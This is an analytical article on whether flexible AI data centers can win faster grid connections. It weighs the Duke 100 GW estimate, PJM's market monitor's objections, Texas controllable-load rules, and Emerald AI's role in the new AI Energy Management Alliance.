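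Aligned probably had good reasons to choose the battery anyway. It is a landlord, so relying on software would have required its tenants to agree to slower jobs. A battery doesn't require their agreement, and the utility can meter it. The battery's total cost, perhaps $15.5 million, is also small compared with the value of a larger connection. For landlords like Aligned, which make up much of the data center industry, a battery may be the better product even when it costs more.

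GridCARE and Emerald AI could also work together, since GridCARE finds where flexibility would help and Emerald AI provides it. But the Hillsboro project has a stated number of megawatts that a utility planned to connect early in return for flexibility, and Emerald AI has yet to publish such a figure. The utility remains cautious about the approach. Bekkedahl calls it "just a bridging strategy" until new lines are ready, and says of the longer-term plan, "We want to see it in action before we believe it."

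### Which work can flex as AI use grows

Roberts also asked whether the supply of flexible work would shrink as more computing goes to answering users. Sivaram thinks the division between training and inference is too simple. He expects many companies to fine-tune openly available models for their own needs, and much inference isn't urgent. For example, an operator can pause or move work for a chemistry laboratory that wants protein models by next week.

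The largest training runs are still the exception. Sivaram conceded on MCJ that an operator should probably neither pause nor move them. Mughees and colleagues note that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. That many chips would need about 21 MW, so a single run could fill a fairly large data center and leave Conductor with nothing else to slow.

Live requests are hard to delay, but an operator can sometimes move them to another site. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (Pyltsov and Zeng, 2026) models three 25 MW data centers on a small test grid and assumes that 20% of requests are offline work that nobody is waiting for. In the model, restricting the power lines to one site raised the local price of electricity from $57 to $2,413 per megawatt-hour, and the site cut its power by 44%. The other two sites took over much of its work. Every chatbot and coding request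 was still answered, but 14% of the offline requests went unserved.

The result is encouraging because disrupting a fairly small amount of offline work was enough to protect all the other work, but it depended on the other sites having spare chips. When Pyltsov and Zeng instead limited the site to 10 MW, 24% of offline requests and 3% of chatbot requests went unserved.

Independent estimates of the flexible share vary widely, partly because they count different things. Li's figure of about 12% for Alibaba's fleet covers only low-priority work that an operator could stop immediately. Ji and colleagues ran another set of simulations, in which the scheduler had information about future jobs. The scheduler could cut peak power by 19.6% when the queue was short but by only 4.9% when the data center was busy.

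That difference is awkward for Emerald AI's business. Its most eager customers can't get enough power for all the computing they could sell, so their chips are probably busy nearly all the time. They gain the most from a larger grid connection but have the least idle capacity for catching up on delayed work.

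## Can grids rely on flexible data centers, and would they free 100 gigawatts?

A 2025 Duke University study estimated that the American grid could take on about 100 GW of flexible data centers. The estimate assumes much deeper cuts in power use than Emerald AI has reported from any trial, and it leaves out the limits of local power lines. It also assumes that every data center makes the cuts, but PJM, the largest American grid operator, has had no reliable way to enforce them.

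### How the Duke researchers got the number

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) starts with hourly electricity demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each area. Together, these areas account for about 95% of US peak demand.

For each area, the researchers found the highest summer and highest winter demand in those nine years. They assumed the area could serve that much demand again, since planners had prepared for it. Then they added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went above the record for that season, they cut the new load by the difference. Finally, they adjusted the size of the new load until the energy cut in an average year matched a chosen share of what the load would use running nonstop.

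As in the earlier example of the small grid, the new load can use whatever capacity the other customers leave unused. But here the limit is the previous record for demand, so if the other customers reach it again, the data centers must stop drawing any power from the grid.

| Share of yearly energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut | Hours with a cut above 25% | Hours with a cut above 50% |
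|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 35 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 71 | 22 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 142 | 43 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 721 | 204 |

The hours are averages across the 22 areas. The last two columns follow from the researchers' count of hours when at least 75% or 50% of the new load could keep running. The popular figure of 100 GW is the 98 GW in the second row, rounded.

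Regions differ in how much of that total they could take. At the 0.5% level, PJM could take about 18 GW, the Midwestern operator MISO 15 GW and Texas 10 GW. Areas where demand is usually far below its peak could add the most new demand for their size. California could add less, because its average demand in the season with the most cuts is 76% of that season's peak.

The regional figures are small compared with what developers have requested. In Texas, 205 GW of requests qualified for ERCOT's first batch of connection studies, about 20 times the room that the Duke researchers found there. Most of those projects may never be built, but even a tenth of the 205 GW would be about twice that room.

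### The 25% cut and the 200 hours

In their preprint on the Phoenix trial, Colangelo and colleagues make the estimate sound easier to achieve. They write that as much as 100 GW of data centers could connect if the facilities gave up about a quarter of their power for at most 200 hours a year, which they call "far less than 1% of the time".

But 200 hours is 2.3% of a year. A 25% cut for 200 hours reduces energy use by as much as a complete shutdown for 50 hours, or about 0.6% of the year's energy. The preprint seems to confuse a share of energy with a share of time.

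The 25% figure is more misleading than the slip about time. At the 0.5% level, the new load's cuts add up to 44 hours at full power, spread over 177 hours, so the average cut is about 25%. But a data center that could never cut more than 25% would not cut enough in 71 of those hours. In the worst hour, other customers' demand matches the old record, leaving no room for the new load. If 98 GW of data centers could each cut only 25%, they would still draw 73.5 GW in their areas' record hours. Those hours don't all fall on the same day, but each area would have to deal with its own excess.

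The 40% cut in London would be enough for more of the hours, but not for the roughly 22 that require cutting more than half the load. A data center could get through those with batteries or generators, or by sending most of its work elsewhere, all of which Norris and colleagues count as flexibility. The study is therefore evidence about data centers that can draw almost no power from the grid for a few hours a year. It doesn't show that the grid has room for 100 GW of data centers whose only flexibility is slowing some of their jobs, as in Phoenix.

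### What the estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues call their work a first-order assessment and warn that it is not an accurate estimate of how much load the system can add. They compared each area's total demand with its past peak, but their main omission was not modeling how power would flow through the network. A new data center could keep PJM's total demand below the record and still overload the line or substation that supplies it. Utilities would then have to expand the network, or the data center would have to cut its power use more often than the study implies.

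The researchers also left out how quickly power plants can start and change their output. And they used peak demand to identify the hours when a grid could run short, which works less well as solar power grows. A grid may have plenty of power at 4 p.m., when demand is highest, and run short at 8 p.m., when demand is lower but the sun has set. A data center that cut its power only when demand approached a record would not help at 8 p.m.

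Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low. A real data center doesn't draw its full power every hour, so it would need to cut its use by less. Grids are also supposed to keep a reserve of power plants beyond the highest demand they expect, and the estimate doesn't count that reserve as room for new load.

PJM no longer has that reserve to spare. Its capacity auction for 2026–27 came up 209 MW short of the required reserve, and the next one was 6,517 MW short. Monitoring Analytics, which independently monitors PJM's markets, reports these shortfalls in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and blames them almost entirely on existing and forecast data centers.

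### Would data centers take part?

Other critics of the estimate doubt companies' willingness to take part more than they doubt the arithmetic. Mytton argues in *If only data centers would participate in demand response* that data centers are unlikely to adopt demand response in any meaningful way, and calls the idea a classic case of research cut off from commercial reality.

Norris and colleagues acknowledge that few data centers have joined demand response programs since 2012, even though researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that year that data centers could typically shed 10% of their load within six to 15 minutes. Operators feared breaking their promises to customers, landlords had to coordinate many tenants, and the payments were small. Norris and colleagues expect this to change because AI companies now badly want power and more of their work can wait.

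Google has agreed to build 1 GW of demand response into its data centers in the South and Midwest, according to E&E News' *New rules could make data centers grid assets*. This is some evidence that large operators will commit to flexibility, but 1 GW is about 1% of what the Duke estimate requires. Demand response in all American wholesale markets totaled 33 GW in 2023, and most of it did not involve computing.

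The research on flexible jobs also suggests a narrower role for software. Li and the Georgia Tech researchers estimated cuts of roughly 5% to 20%, which would cover many of the mild hours in the Duke study but few of the severe ones.

On Volts, Roberts said the Duke study also found that making 20% of new demand flexible would avoid a fifth of new gas plants. That figure can't come from the 100 GW calculation, which didn't model what kinds of power plants companies would build.

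### Why PJM's monitor called flexibility a fiction

In November 2025, Monitoring Analytics called flexible data center load a "regulatory fiction" in a report. The phrase became the best-known attack on the idea. Monitoring Analytics had explained its reasoning a month earlier in *PJM CIFP Proposal* (2025), a memo for PJM's talks on connecting large customers.

The monitor says that PJM doesn't have enough power plants to serve the new data centers reliably, and that if PJM connects them anyway, it will be "allocating blackouts rather than ensuring reliability". The monitor wants each large data center to bring new generation that can serve it in every hour of the year, plus a reserve. Data centers that do so would connect sooner, while the others would wait in a queue until there was enough capacity.

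According to the memo, demand response is not equivalent to a new power plant. A flexible data center would have to stop whenever the customers who had paid for capacity needed that capacity. It couldn't limit its cuts to declared emergencies, or to the few hours that its backup generators are allowed to run.

The monitor adds that such interruptions could be frequent, because forecasts put new data center demand in PJM at about 30 GW. The Duke results support this, showing that PJM could take 23.6 GW at the 1% curtailment level. At that level, the average area needs some cut in 366 hours a year, and 30 GW would require more curtailment.

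The November report estimated how much more other customers would pay if some data centers opted out of being flexible. Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction* describes a scenario in which PJM adds 20 GW of data centers. If all of them act as demand response, other customers pay an extra $396 million a year for capacity. If a tenth of the load opts out and the shortage pushes the auction to scarcity prices, the extra cost rises to $5.48 billion. Bloomberg's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025) also gives the $5.48 billion figure.

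The jump is so large because everyone in the auction pays the higher price, not just the data centers that caused it. Divided among the 2 GW that opted out, the difference is about $2.5 million a year for each inflexible megawatt. The same model is good evidence for flexibility, since it implies that 20 GW of data centers, slightly more than the Duke estimate for PJM, would add relatively little to capacity costs if they all took part.

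By March 2026, the monitor was offering curtailment as a second choice. It says in its annual report that data centers without their own generation could be subject to curtailment before existing demand response customers, as long as PJM enforces this on each data center and doesn't pay for it. This is fairly close to Emerald AI's proposal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a data center's commitment to curtail would be binding and how often it would have to curtail.

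### The record of demand response

Monitoring Analytics reports that PJM's demand response has "significantly under performed" in recent hot and cold weather. Part of the problem is how PJM measures demand response.

Suppose PJM charges a factory for 10 MW of capacity, based on its use at earlier peaks. The factory sells 4 MW of demand response, promising to drop to 6 MW when PJM calls. On the day of a call, one production line happens to be closed, so the factory would have used only 7 MW anyway. It drops to 6.5 MW.

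PJM subtracts 6.5 MW from 10 MW and credits the factory with a 3.5 MW cut, or 88% of what it promised. But the call reduced the factory's demand by only 0.5 MW. The monitor wants PJM to divide that reduction by the 1 MW the factory needed to cut from its expected level, which would give a score of 50%. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM counted customers as responding when their demand was already low for other reasons.

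Demand response is also hard to target by location. A provider can combine many small customers across a whole zone, and PJM doesn't know which part of the network each one relies on. If a line near Ashburn is overloaded, PJM can't call on just the customers who would relieve it.

The penalties are also weak. They apply only during certain declared emergencies, which the monitor considers extremely unlikely under PJM's current practice. PJM also caps the penalties at 1.5 times the yearly capacity price. At a capacity price of about $330 per megawatt per day, a customer could lose at most around $180,000 per megawatt a year, which a megawatt of H100 chips earns in about 86 hours.

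A single large data center avoids some of these problems because it has one known location and the utility can read its meter every few minutes. A limit on its total draw would also be easier to check than a reduction from an estimated baseline. If a site with a 75 MW connection must drop to 50 MW, the utility doesn't have to estimate what it would otherwise have used. The weak penalties would remain unless PJM changed its rules.

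### Emerald AI's answer

Sivaram accepts much of the criticism but argues that AI data centers are a new kind of flexible customer, not covered by demand response's past record. On Volts, he agreed that the performance of demand response "just hasn't been great" and said that if a data center gets a faster connection by promising to be flexible, that promise must be legally and technically enforceable. He suggests enforcing it through financial penalties, loss of the connection after repeated failures, and a breaker that the utility can open.

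Losing the connection would be by far the strongest deterrent. A site that ignored a three-hour request to give up 25 MW would keep about $160,000 worth of H100 computing, but losing those 25 MW for good would cost it about $460 million in revenue a year. No sensible operator would take that risk if it believed the utility would follow through.

A data center may not believe a utility's threat to disconnect it for repeatedly failing to cut its power use, because the utility would lose one of its biggest customers and local officials may lose tax revenue. A rule that allows two failures before disconnection also leaves the grid short of power twice. A breaker is a more convincing threat because the utility can use it to cut the data center's power during the emergency.

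Enforcement can also discourage a data center from refusing to cut its power use, but a contract can't prevent a software fault like the one that may have pushed the California building above its limit. Planners deal with unreliable power plants by counting on less than their full output, and they could treat data centers the same way. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to rate demand response on its actual performance instead of assuming that it always delivers. Emerald AI would then need a public record of commercial events, including failures, before a planner could count on much of the power reduction its customers promise.

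### Texas and the bid to curtail

Arushi Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald AI, also thinks the monitor is right about PJM's present rules. In *Dispatchability, Not Vibes* (Frank, 2025), she quotes her earlier argument that no payment would persuade a big AI data center to curtail its power use. She thinks the offer of a faster connection could persuade it to accept a binding duty to follow the grid operator's instructions.

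Texas has a category for flexible loads, the controllable load resource, which Frank compares to a power plant in reverse. A power plant offers to produce electricity when the price rises above a certain level, while a controllable load bids to stop using it above a price of its own. The grid operator's dispatch system compares all the offers and bids, accounts for the limits of the power lines, and sends each participant an instruction.

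A 75 MW data center might bid to give up 25 MW when the price reaches $2,000 per megawatt-hour. If the price at its location rises above that, ERCOT tells it to cut its draw from the grid to 50 MW, and it has to comply. It could use a battery or a generator, or slow its jobs, and ERCOT wouldn't need to know which. Frank says such a customer is allowed to report itself as unavailable only when it isn't using power, so it can't decide during a shortage that its work has become too important to interrupt.

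Prices set at each location help with full power lines, a problem the Duke researchers left out. When a line into one part of the network is full, the price rises only there, so the operator can ask the data center in that area to use less power even when there is no statewide peak.

ERCOT already had more than 750 MW of cryptocurrency mining and similar computing registered as controllable loads in 2023. By November 2025, it had adopted a rule, NPRR 1188, that would dispatch and charge these customers by their exact location. Frank expected the rule to take effect within two years, so the full system may not be running until late 2027.

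Frank was also sponsoring a second change, PGRR 134, to ERCOT's planning rules. Under it, ERCOT would study a data center differently if it committed to being controllable, and could connect it sooner. In August 2026, Sivaram praised ERCOT's framework and described data centers connecting as "provisional" controllable loads. Developers need to know how long a provisional load's duty to curtail will last. ERCOT was still working through its first batch of connection requests that autumn.

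A separate Texas law, Senate Bill 6, gives even data centers that don't volunteer a reason to prepare for power cuts. According to Frank, it requires large customers seeking grid power to plan how to protect their computing if the utility disconnects them.

### PJM's attempts at a binding rule

In August 2025, PJM made a stricter proposal to classify new customers of 50 MW or more as "non-capacity-backed load", meaning that PJM would not buy capacity for them and could make them cut their power use. Data center companies and utilities opposed the mandatory cuts, and Canary Media, a clean energy news site, reported that their arguments had prevailed so far.

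That November, PJM's members voted on 12 proposals for large customers but deadlocked, according to Latitude Media. Days later, the monitor took the dispute to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most American wholesale power markets. Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025) objected to PJM connecting data centers that it couldn't serve reliably.

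PJM has since revived the idea as "connect and manage". A data center without its own new generation could connect before there was enough capacity for it, but PJM could curtail it ahead of other customers. This resembles the monitor's second choice. It would suit Emerald AI well, because a data center would have to be able to cut its power use to connect.

The plan's value depends on details such as how many hours of cuts a data center must accept and whether PJM can instruct one site at a time. Frank believes PJM can work these details out, but not quickly. Its demand response rules suit groups of small customers, and federal and state regulators split authority over large ones.

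In 2026, a PJM spokesman told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the talks should produce "one or more" proposals for FERC in the coming months. After the July 2026 capacity auction, Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, still complained to Utility Dive that PJM was acting as if it were "business as usual". A developer in PJM therefore can't yet count on connect and manage for a faster connection.

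### Federal rules and British non-firm connections

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has directed FERC to standardize how large customers connect to the grid, according to the *Rethinking Load Growth* news page of the Nicholas Institute, the Duke center that published the study. FERC followed in June 2026 with an action covering six grid operators. ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority, so Texas can keep its own system.

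National rules could help Emerald AI by letting it sell on similar terms in many places. But an earlier FERC reform suggests that rules alone may not be enough. Order 2222 required grid operators to open their markets to groups of small batteries, solar panels and flexible customers. A presentation published by the Energy Systems Integration Group notes that the operators complied but questions whether anyone takes part at scale. From this, it concludes that planners must assume a data center will use nearly its full power unless its flexibility is "defined, measured, and enforceable".

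FERC commissioner Judy Chang said at an energy conference that price signals are clearly not enough to drive investment in flexible demand. Frank starts from the same problem. Making flexibility a condition of the connection agreement would address that problem more directly than a higher payment would.

Great Britain's non-firm connections are simpler. The network may cut such a customer's power to zero, so a planner can leave the data center out of peak demand entirely. This comes closest to what the Duke calculation requires in its worst hours. In March 2026 the partners in the London trial were still calling for wider use of these connections, while much of Ofgem's consultation that year dealt with clearing unrealistic projects from the queue.

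If a non-firm connection lets the network switch off the whole site, slowing 40% of the work helps only when the network accepts a partial cut first. Otherwise, the data center needs enough batteries or generators to run its most important jobs without the grid, and the main task of Emerald AI's Conductor is to reduce the remaining work to what they can power.

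## Why did Emerald AI help found the alliance, and does its case in Fortune hold?

Emerald AI's software is most valuable where utilities reward flexible data centers with faster or larger grid connections, which few utilities do yet. On September 16, 2026, the company joined Google and Nvidia in launching the AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA) to campaign for such rewards. Varun Sivaram made the case in Fortune the same day. He is right that flexible data centers can help hold down electricity bills, but they do so only under conditions that don't always apply. His arguments about China and off-grid data centers are weaker.

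### Who belongs to the alliance

The alliance is technically a relaunch, according to *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026). An earlier group with the same initials, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, had lobbied for demand response companies since 2014, but Sivaram told reporters that it had become largely inactive. Frank Lacey, an energy industry executive, will be the relaunched group's executive director.

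*Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists all 18 launch partners: Anthropic, Analog Devices, National Grid, AES, RWE, Constellation, NRG, Calibrant Energy, Camus, ClearPath, Encoord, Fluence, Generate Capital, GridUnity, PassKey, Splight, Verrus and Voltus. With the three founders, that makes 21 organizations, although Harder counts 20.

Several of them already had ties to Emerald AI. RWE and National Grid are investors, and AES and Constellation had been working with Emerald AI and Nvidia since March. National Grid's partnership with Emerald AI also includes developing technical standards for flexible data centers. Tyler Norris, who led the Duke study and advises Emerald AI, is now Google's head of advanced energy market innovation. Such overlaps are normal in a trade group, but they mean the membership list isn't an independent endorsement of Emerald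 AI's approach.

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta aren't on the list. Parker names regional grid operators among the groups the alliance brings together, but none was a launch partner. The founders don't appear to have published the alliance's budget, its membership fees or how its members make decisions.

### What it wants from regulators

Parker sets out four principles:

- Utilities and data centers should agree before connection on how a site will behave during brief faults, shortages and emergencies.
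- The industry should use common technical requirements, performance measures and rules for sharing data.
- Customers that make credible, verifiable promises of flexibility should get a faster route to a connection.
- Each customer's share of connection costs should reflect the costs and benefits it brings to the grid, including any upgrades it helps to avoid.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium* that the alliance will begin by developing best practices, which it hopes builders will adopt before they switch on new data centers. These practices are needed, since data center companies and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines in June, according to Trabish (2026) in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*.

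The alliance doesn't appear to have announced any standards or new members between its launch and early December, and regulators and grid operators did not wait for it. In November, five regional grid operators sent FERC proposals for new rules on large customers (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexibility, new generation and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC had started this process in June, three months before the alliance took its present form.

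### Sivaram's argument

In Fortune, Sivaram starts with electricity bills, which have risen across the country. People worry that data centers will push them higher by forcing utilities to expand the grid. He argues that a flexible data center avoids the hours of peak demand that cause the most expensive upgrades, so the utility can sell more electricity using the equipment it already has, which holds down rates for everyone.

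The same flexibility lets the data center connect sooner. Sivaram says a new American data center can wait a decade or more for a grid connection (in July 2025 he said five to 10 years), and that this delay endangers the country's security and its ability to compete with China in AI. He therefore asks governors and regulators to offer faster and larger connections to data centers that commit to flexibility. Otherwise, he warns, developers will build campuses that generate their own electricity, and everyone else's costs will rise.

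To support this, he cites the 100 GW estimate, which he says requires data centers to be "just moderately flexible", although they could draw almost no power from the grid in the Duke study's worst hours. He also cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, that each 10% increase in grid use lowers rates by about 3.4%.

### When a data center lowers bills

A new data center lowers other customers' rates if it pays the utility more than it costs to serve. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so its customers pay an average of $100 each. A data center then arrives and buys another million megawatt-hours a year, about what a 114 MW site would use running nonstop. If regulators pass any surplus or shortfall on to the other customers, four outcomes are possible:

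| Situation | Data center pays | Cost of serving it | Other customers pay per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing grid has room | $100 million | $60 million | $96 |
| Utility has to build plants and lines | $100 million | $140 million | $104 |
| Grid has room, but the data center negotiates a discount | $70 million | $60 million | $99 |
| Utility has to build, and a special rate makes the data center pay for it | $140 million | $140 million | $100 |

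Flexibility can move a data center from the second row to the first. That part of Sivaram's argument is sound, and Brattle Group's analysis follows the same logic. In presenting its results, Brattle explains that if demand grows but the utility uses its system no better than before, new customers cost more than they pay and everyone's rates go up.

The 3.4% comes from Brattle Group's *The Untapped Grid* (2026). It is an average for 2030 and assumes that electricity sales grow by 20% to 30%, according to Utility Dive. With the same growth but no better use of the grid, rates would rise by 1.4%. A household that pays $150 a month would pay about $5 less instead of about $2 more.

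Some of the savings come from distributed resources, such as home batteries, which a utility could use without any flexible data centers. Latitude Media describes Brattle's example of a midsize utility that serves a gigawatt of new demand with a mix of the two. Its rates end up 4.8% lower than if it had only built new infrastructure, which matches the gap between a 3.4% fall and a 1.4% rise.

Even in the favorable case, the utility would have to build quite a lot. If the 10% gain means that average use of the grid rises from 50% to 55% of its capacity, and sales grow by 20% to 30%, the utility needs 9% to 18% more capacity. Sivaram's phrase "each 10 percent gain" also suggests that the saving repeats, but the first improvements are probably the cheapest, because later ones would require data centers to cut their power more often.

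Brattle's estimate of national savings covers vertically integrated utilities, which own both power plants and power lines and charge rates based on their costs. Where a utility buys capacity at auction, as many in PJM's region do, a data center can raise everyone's bills by pushing up the auction price, even if it pays for its own connection. Flexibility might help more there if PJM doesn't have to buy capacity for the flexible load.

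The estimate's sponsors also have an interest in the result. Brattle Group produced it for GridLab, an energy research organization, and the Utilize Coalition, whose members include Google and Verrus. Coalition members reviewed a draft. Google therefore helped commission the estimate that Sivaram used to promote an alliance Google co-founded. The reasoning behind the estimate is standard, and the sponsors' interest doesn't make the number wrong, but it would be more convincing if someone without that interest had reached a similar figure.

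Sivaram was more careful on Volts a few weeks earlier. He said bills might rise anyway, for example because utilities have to protect their lines against wildfires, and that a flexible data center would lower them only if all else stayed equal. But he also said that flexible AI is "the only way" for data centers to avoid raising rates. That can't be right, because a special rate can do it too, as in the last row of the table. Trellis (2026) reports that Google has worked with utilities in Minnesota and Nevada on rates that insulate households from the cost of serving data centers. Sivaram also said in the same interview that a heavily used data center probably helps with affordability even if it isn't flexible.

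### Off-grid campuses and China

Sivaram writes that off-grid data centers are "inevitably raising costs for everyone else" because they compete with the public grid for turbines and transformers. They also deprive utilities of large customers whose payments could have helped pay for the network.

The competition for equipment is plausible. A 100 MW campus that ran on 25 MW gas turbines would need four of them, plus at least one spare. A flexible data center on a grid with room might need no new turbines. Factories are already struggling to meet demand, so the campus's order would raise prices or delay deliveries for other buyers.

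But "inevitably" is too strong. A data center that connects to a grid without spare generation also needs new power plants, even if the utility or another company buys the turbines. PJM is already short of its required reserve. Connecting the campus to such a grid would save a spare turbine or two and perhaps some capacity at the peak, but not the whole plant. Solar campuses don't need gas turbines, and Newkirk and colleagues found that off-grid solar with batteries was the cheapest choice in most places once they counted the computing lost while waiting for a connection.

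Losing a large customer hurts other customers only if the large customer would have paid more than it cost to serve. In the example above, an off-grid data center would leave the other customers paying $100, apart from any effect on equipment prices. That is worse for them than the first row of the table but better than the second. They also wouldn't have to pay for new lines if the AI company closed the site after a few years.

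Emerald AI has its own reason to oppose off-grid campuses. A site without a grid connection has no utility asking it to use less power, so its owner has much less need for Conductor. Emerald AI does work with power producers on data centers that have their own generation, but the plan is to connect those to the grid.

The argument about China supports getting power quickly by any means. If a few years' delay could end the United States' lead in AI, an off-grid campus that opens in two years may serve the national interest better than a flexible one that has to wait for regulators to write new rules. Sivaram's concern about China therefore weakens his objection to off-grid sites, unless flexible connections turn out to be at least as fast. It's also hard to tell how much computing the country loses to the queue, since a company that can't connect in Virginia may build in Texas.

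### Google's gigawatt

The largest example of flexible data centers in Sivaram's article is Google, which has contracts with five utilities: Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Through these contracts, Google makes up to 1 GW of its demand available for cuts at peak times, according to The Star's *Google expands utility deals to curb data‑center power use during peak demand* (2026). That is 4,000 times the power of Emerald AI's test cluster in Oregon and about 10 times the planned size of the Manassas data center.

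Google does this by limiting or delaying some of the machine learning work in its data centers, according to Google's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*. It developed the technology itself and doesn't rely on Emerald AI's software. The contracts are good evidence that a large company will agree to be flexible with some of its AI work, and that utilities find the offer useful enough to sign. But the contracts are promises, and records of how much power Google actually cut on the hottest and coldest days would be stronger evidence.

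Google also owns the data centers and runs much of the work inside them, so success there, as at Nvidia's own sites, is weak evidence that a cloud company could persuade its customers to accept slower jobs.

Google's success may also limit Emerald AI's sales. Google built its own system, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta probably can too. If they do, Emerald AI would have to find most of its customers among smaller cloud companies, data center landlords and AI developers that rent computing power.

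### Clean energy in August, bills in September

On Volts in August, David Roberts asked Sivaram whether helping renewable energy was part of his motivation. "It's why I started the company," Sivaram replied. His account of the founding in Fortune the next month doesn't mention clean energy. He traced the company to a conversation with the president of a public power utility and wrote that he had founded it so that data centers could support the grid and their communities.

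Both could be true. Sivaram spent much of his career in renewable energy, and in a March interview with Fortune he linked Conductor to moving computing to wherever electricity is available. His individual investors include John Kerry and, according to a presentation by Emerald AI, the climate investor Tom Steyer. He also said on Volts that flexibility can appeal to both political parties, because people who don't care about the climate still get lower bills and a more reliable grid. He seems to be choosing his reasons to suit the audience, which is ordinary in politics, but the Fortune article omits what he had called his main motive a few weeks earlier.

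The climate case is also harder to make than the case about bills. Shortly before the Volts interview, the journal Nature published a study of how data centers affect emissions. Sivaram said it concluded that AI would be bad for the climate because it would help companies extract oil and gas more effectively, which would outweigh its help to renewable energy. He thought the study "has it flipped". When Roberts pressed him, he said the study had not assumed that Emerald AI, Google and others would make data centers flexible.

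That reply doesn't answer the main point as Sivaram himself described it, because flexibility can change only the emissions from the electricity that data centers use. If AI helps an oil company get more out of a well, the extra oil produces the same emissions no matter when the data center ran.

Even there, emissions could rise or fall. In the London test, the cluster cut its emissions by more than 10% by following a carbon signal. Suppose a 50 MW data center made the same cut all year, and its flexibility also allowed it to grow to 75 MW. Its power use would rise by 50%, and its emissions by about 35% if the mix of power plants stayed the same. Its emissions would fall only if the new demand also led to enough new clean power.

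Sivaram expects that it would. He says that as a renewable energy executive he would have loved to sell to a customer that could use electricity when his plants produced it. But a data center that matches its power use to solar output has to slow down every night, and idle chips cost far more than the electricity they save. A site that cuts its power for 50 or 200 hours a year to get a grid connection will still run through nearly every night. It may help a solar-heavy grid through the evening peak, as the California building did, but most of its electricity must come from whatever other power plants are running.

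Roberts pointed out that AI companies were already turning to gas, including on-site gas plants, and asked when renewables would benefit. Sivaram said they would benefit as soon as the industry had demonstrated flexible demand and scaled it up, so the climate benefit is still a forecast.

### A hard sell to the public

The alliance launched amid a good deal of hostility toward data centers. On the same day, the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago released a poll in which 84% of Americans said they were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. More than half were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Harder thinks it will be difficult to convince communities that such a complicated solution addresses their concerns, and Sivaram conceded to her that flexible data centers are "a wonky topic".

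Most of the public already supports a simpler remedy. In the poll, 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans said that developers should have to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need. The alliance's principle on costs is compatible with that, but it would also give a flexible data center credit for upgrades it avoids. If the utility has to build the upgrade after all, because demand grew or the data center failed to cut its power use, voters may feel that the developer got an undeserved discount.

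Consumer advocates and environmental groups don't appear to have said much publicly about the alliance itself. The most direct skepticism came from a technology journalist, Greenbaum (2026), who doubts in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance* that developers will invest in flexibility if an ordinary connection is cheaper or quicker. This is a fair point where the grid has room, but developers can't get an ordinary connection in places like Santa Clara, where the utility has no spare capacity.

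Greenbaum also worries that easier connections would encourage companies to build far more data centers, which could cancel out the relief each one provides. The alliance exists to get more data centers connected, so this is more of an intended result than a risk, but it will use up the spare capacity on the existing grid. In the Duke study, raising new load from 76 GW to 126 GW more than quadrupled the number of hours with cuts. The first flexible data centers would therefore get the best terms, and later ones would have to cut their power more often or wait for the utility to build more capacity.

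### What Emerald AI would gain

If regulators adopt the alliance's proposals, Emerald AI will have many more potential customers. Conductor would be one way for them to get a grid connection, which is worth far more to them than any demand response payment.

Without published prices, any estimate of the company's gain is rough. The fee assumed earlier, 1% of what the additional chips earn, comes to about $68,000 per megawatt a year. If 100 GW of flexible data centers connected, Emerald AI would receive about $680 million a year if it won a tenth of them, or $68 million if it won 1%. Sivaram told Harder that data centers should qualify only if their flexibility is "verifiable and enforceable". That requirement would protect the grid and also help Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling and reporting power cuts.

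The alliance describes itself as technology-neutral. Parker explains that it wants regulators to judge a data center by how quickly, how predictably and how long it can respond, and by how it behaves in an emergency, rather than by the equipment or software it uses. A developer could therefore qualify with a battery, a generator or its own software, without buying anything from Emerald AI. Some of the alliance's members sell those alternatives. Fluence, for example, makes large batteries, and Voltus manages demand response for other companies.

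The performance measures that the alliance helps to write could favor either Conductor or batteries. A requirement to cut power by a third for 24 hours would favor Conductor, because a battery that lasts that long is expensive. If utilities instead wanted data centers to leave the grid completely for two hours, batteries would have the advantage, since Conductor can't keep live services running without power. A requirement to respond within one second would rule out the response that Emerald AI demonstrated in London, but a battery could meet it.
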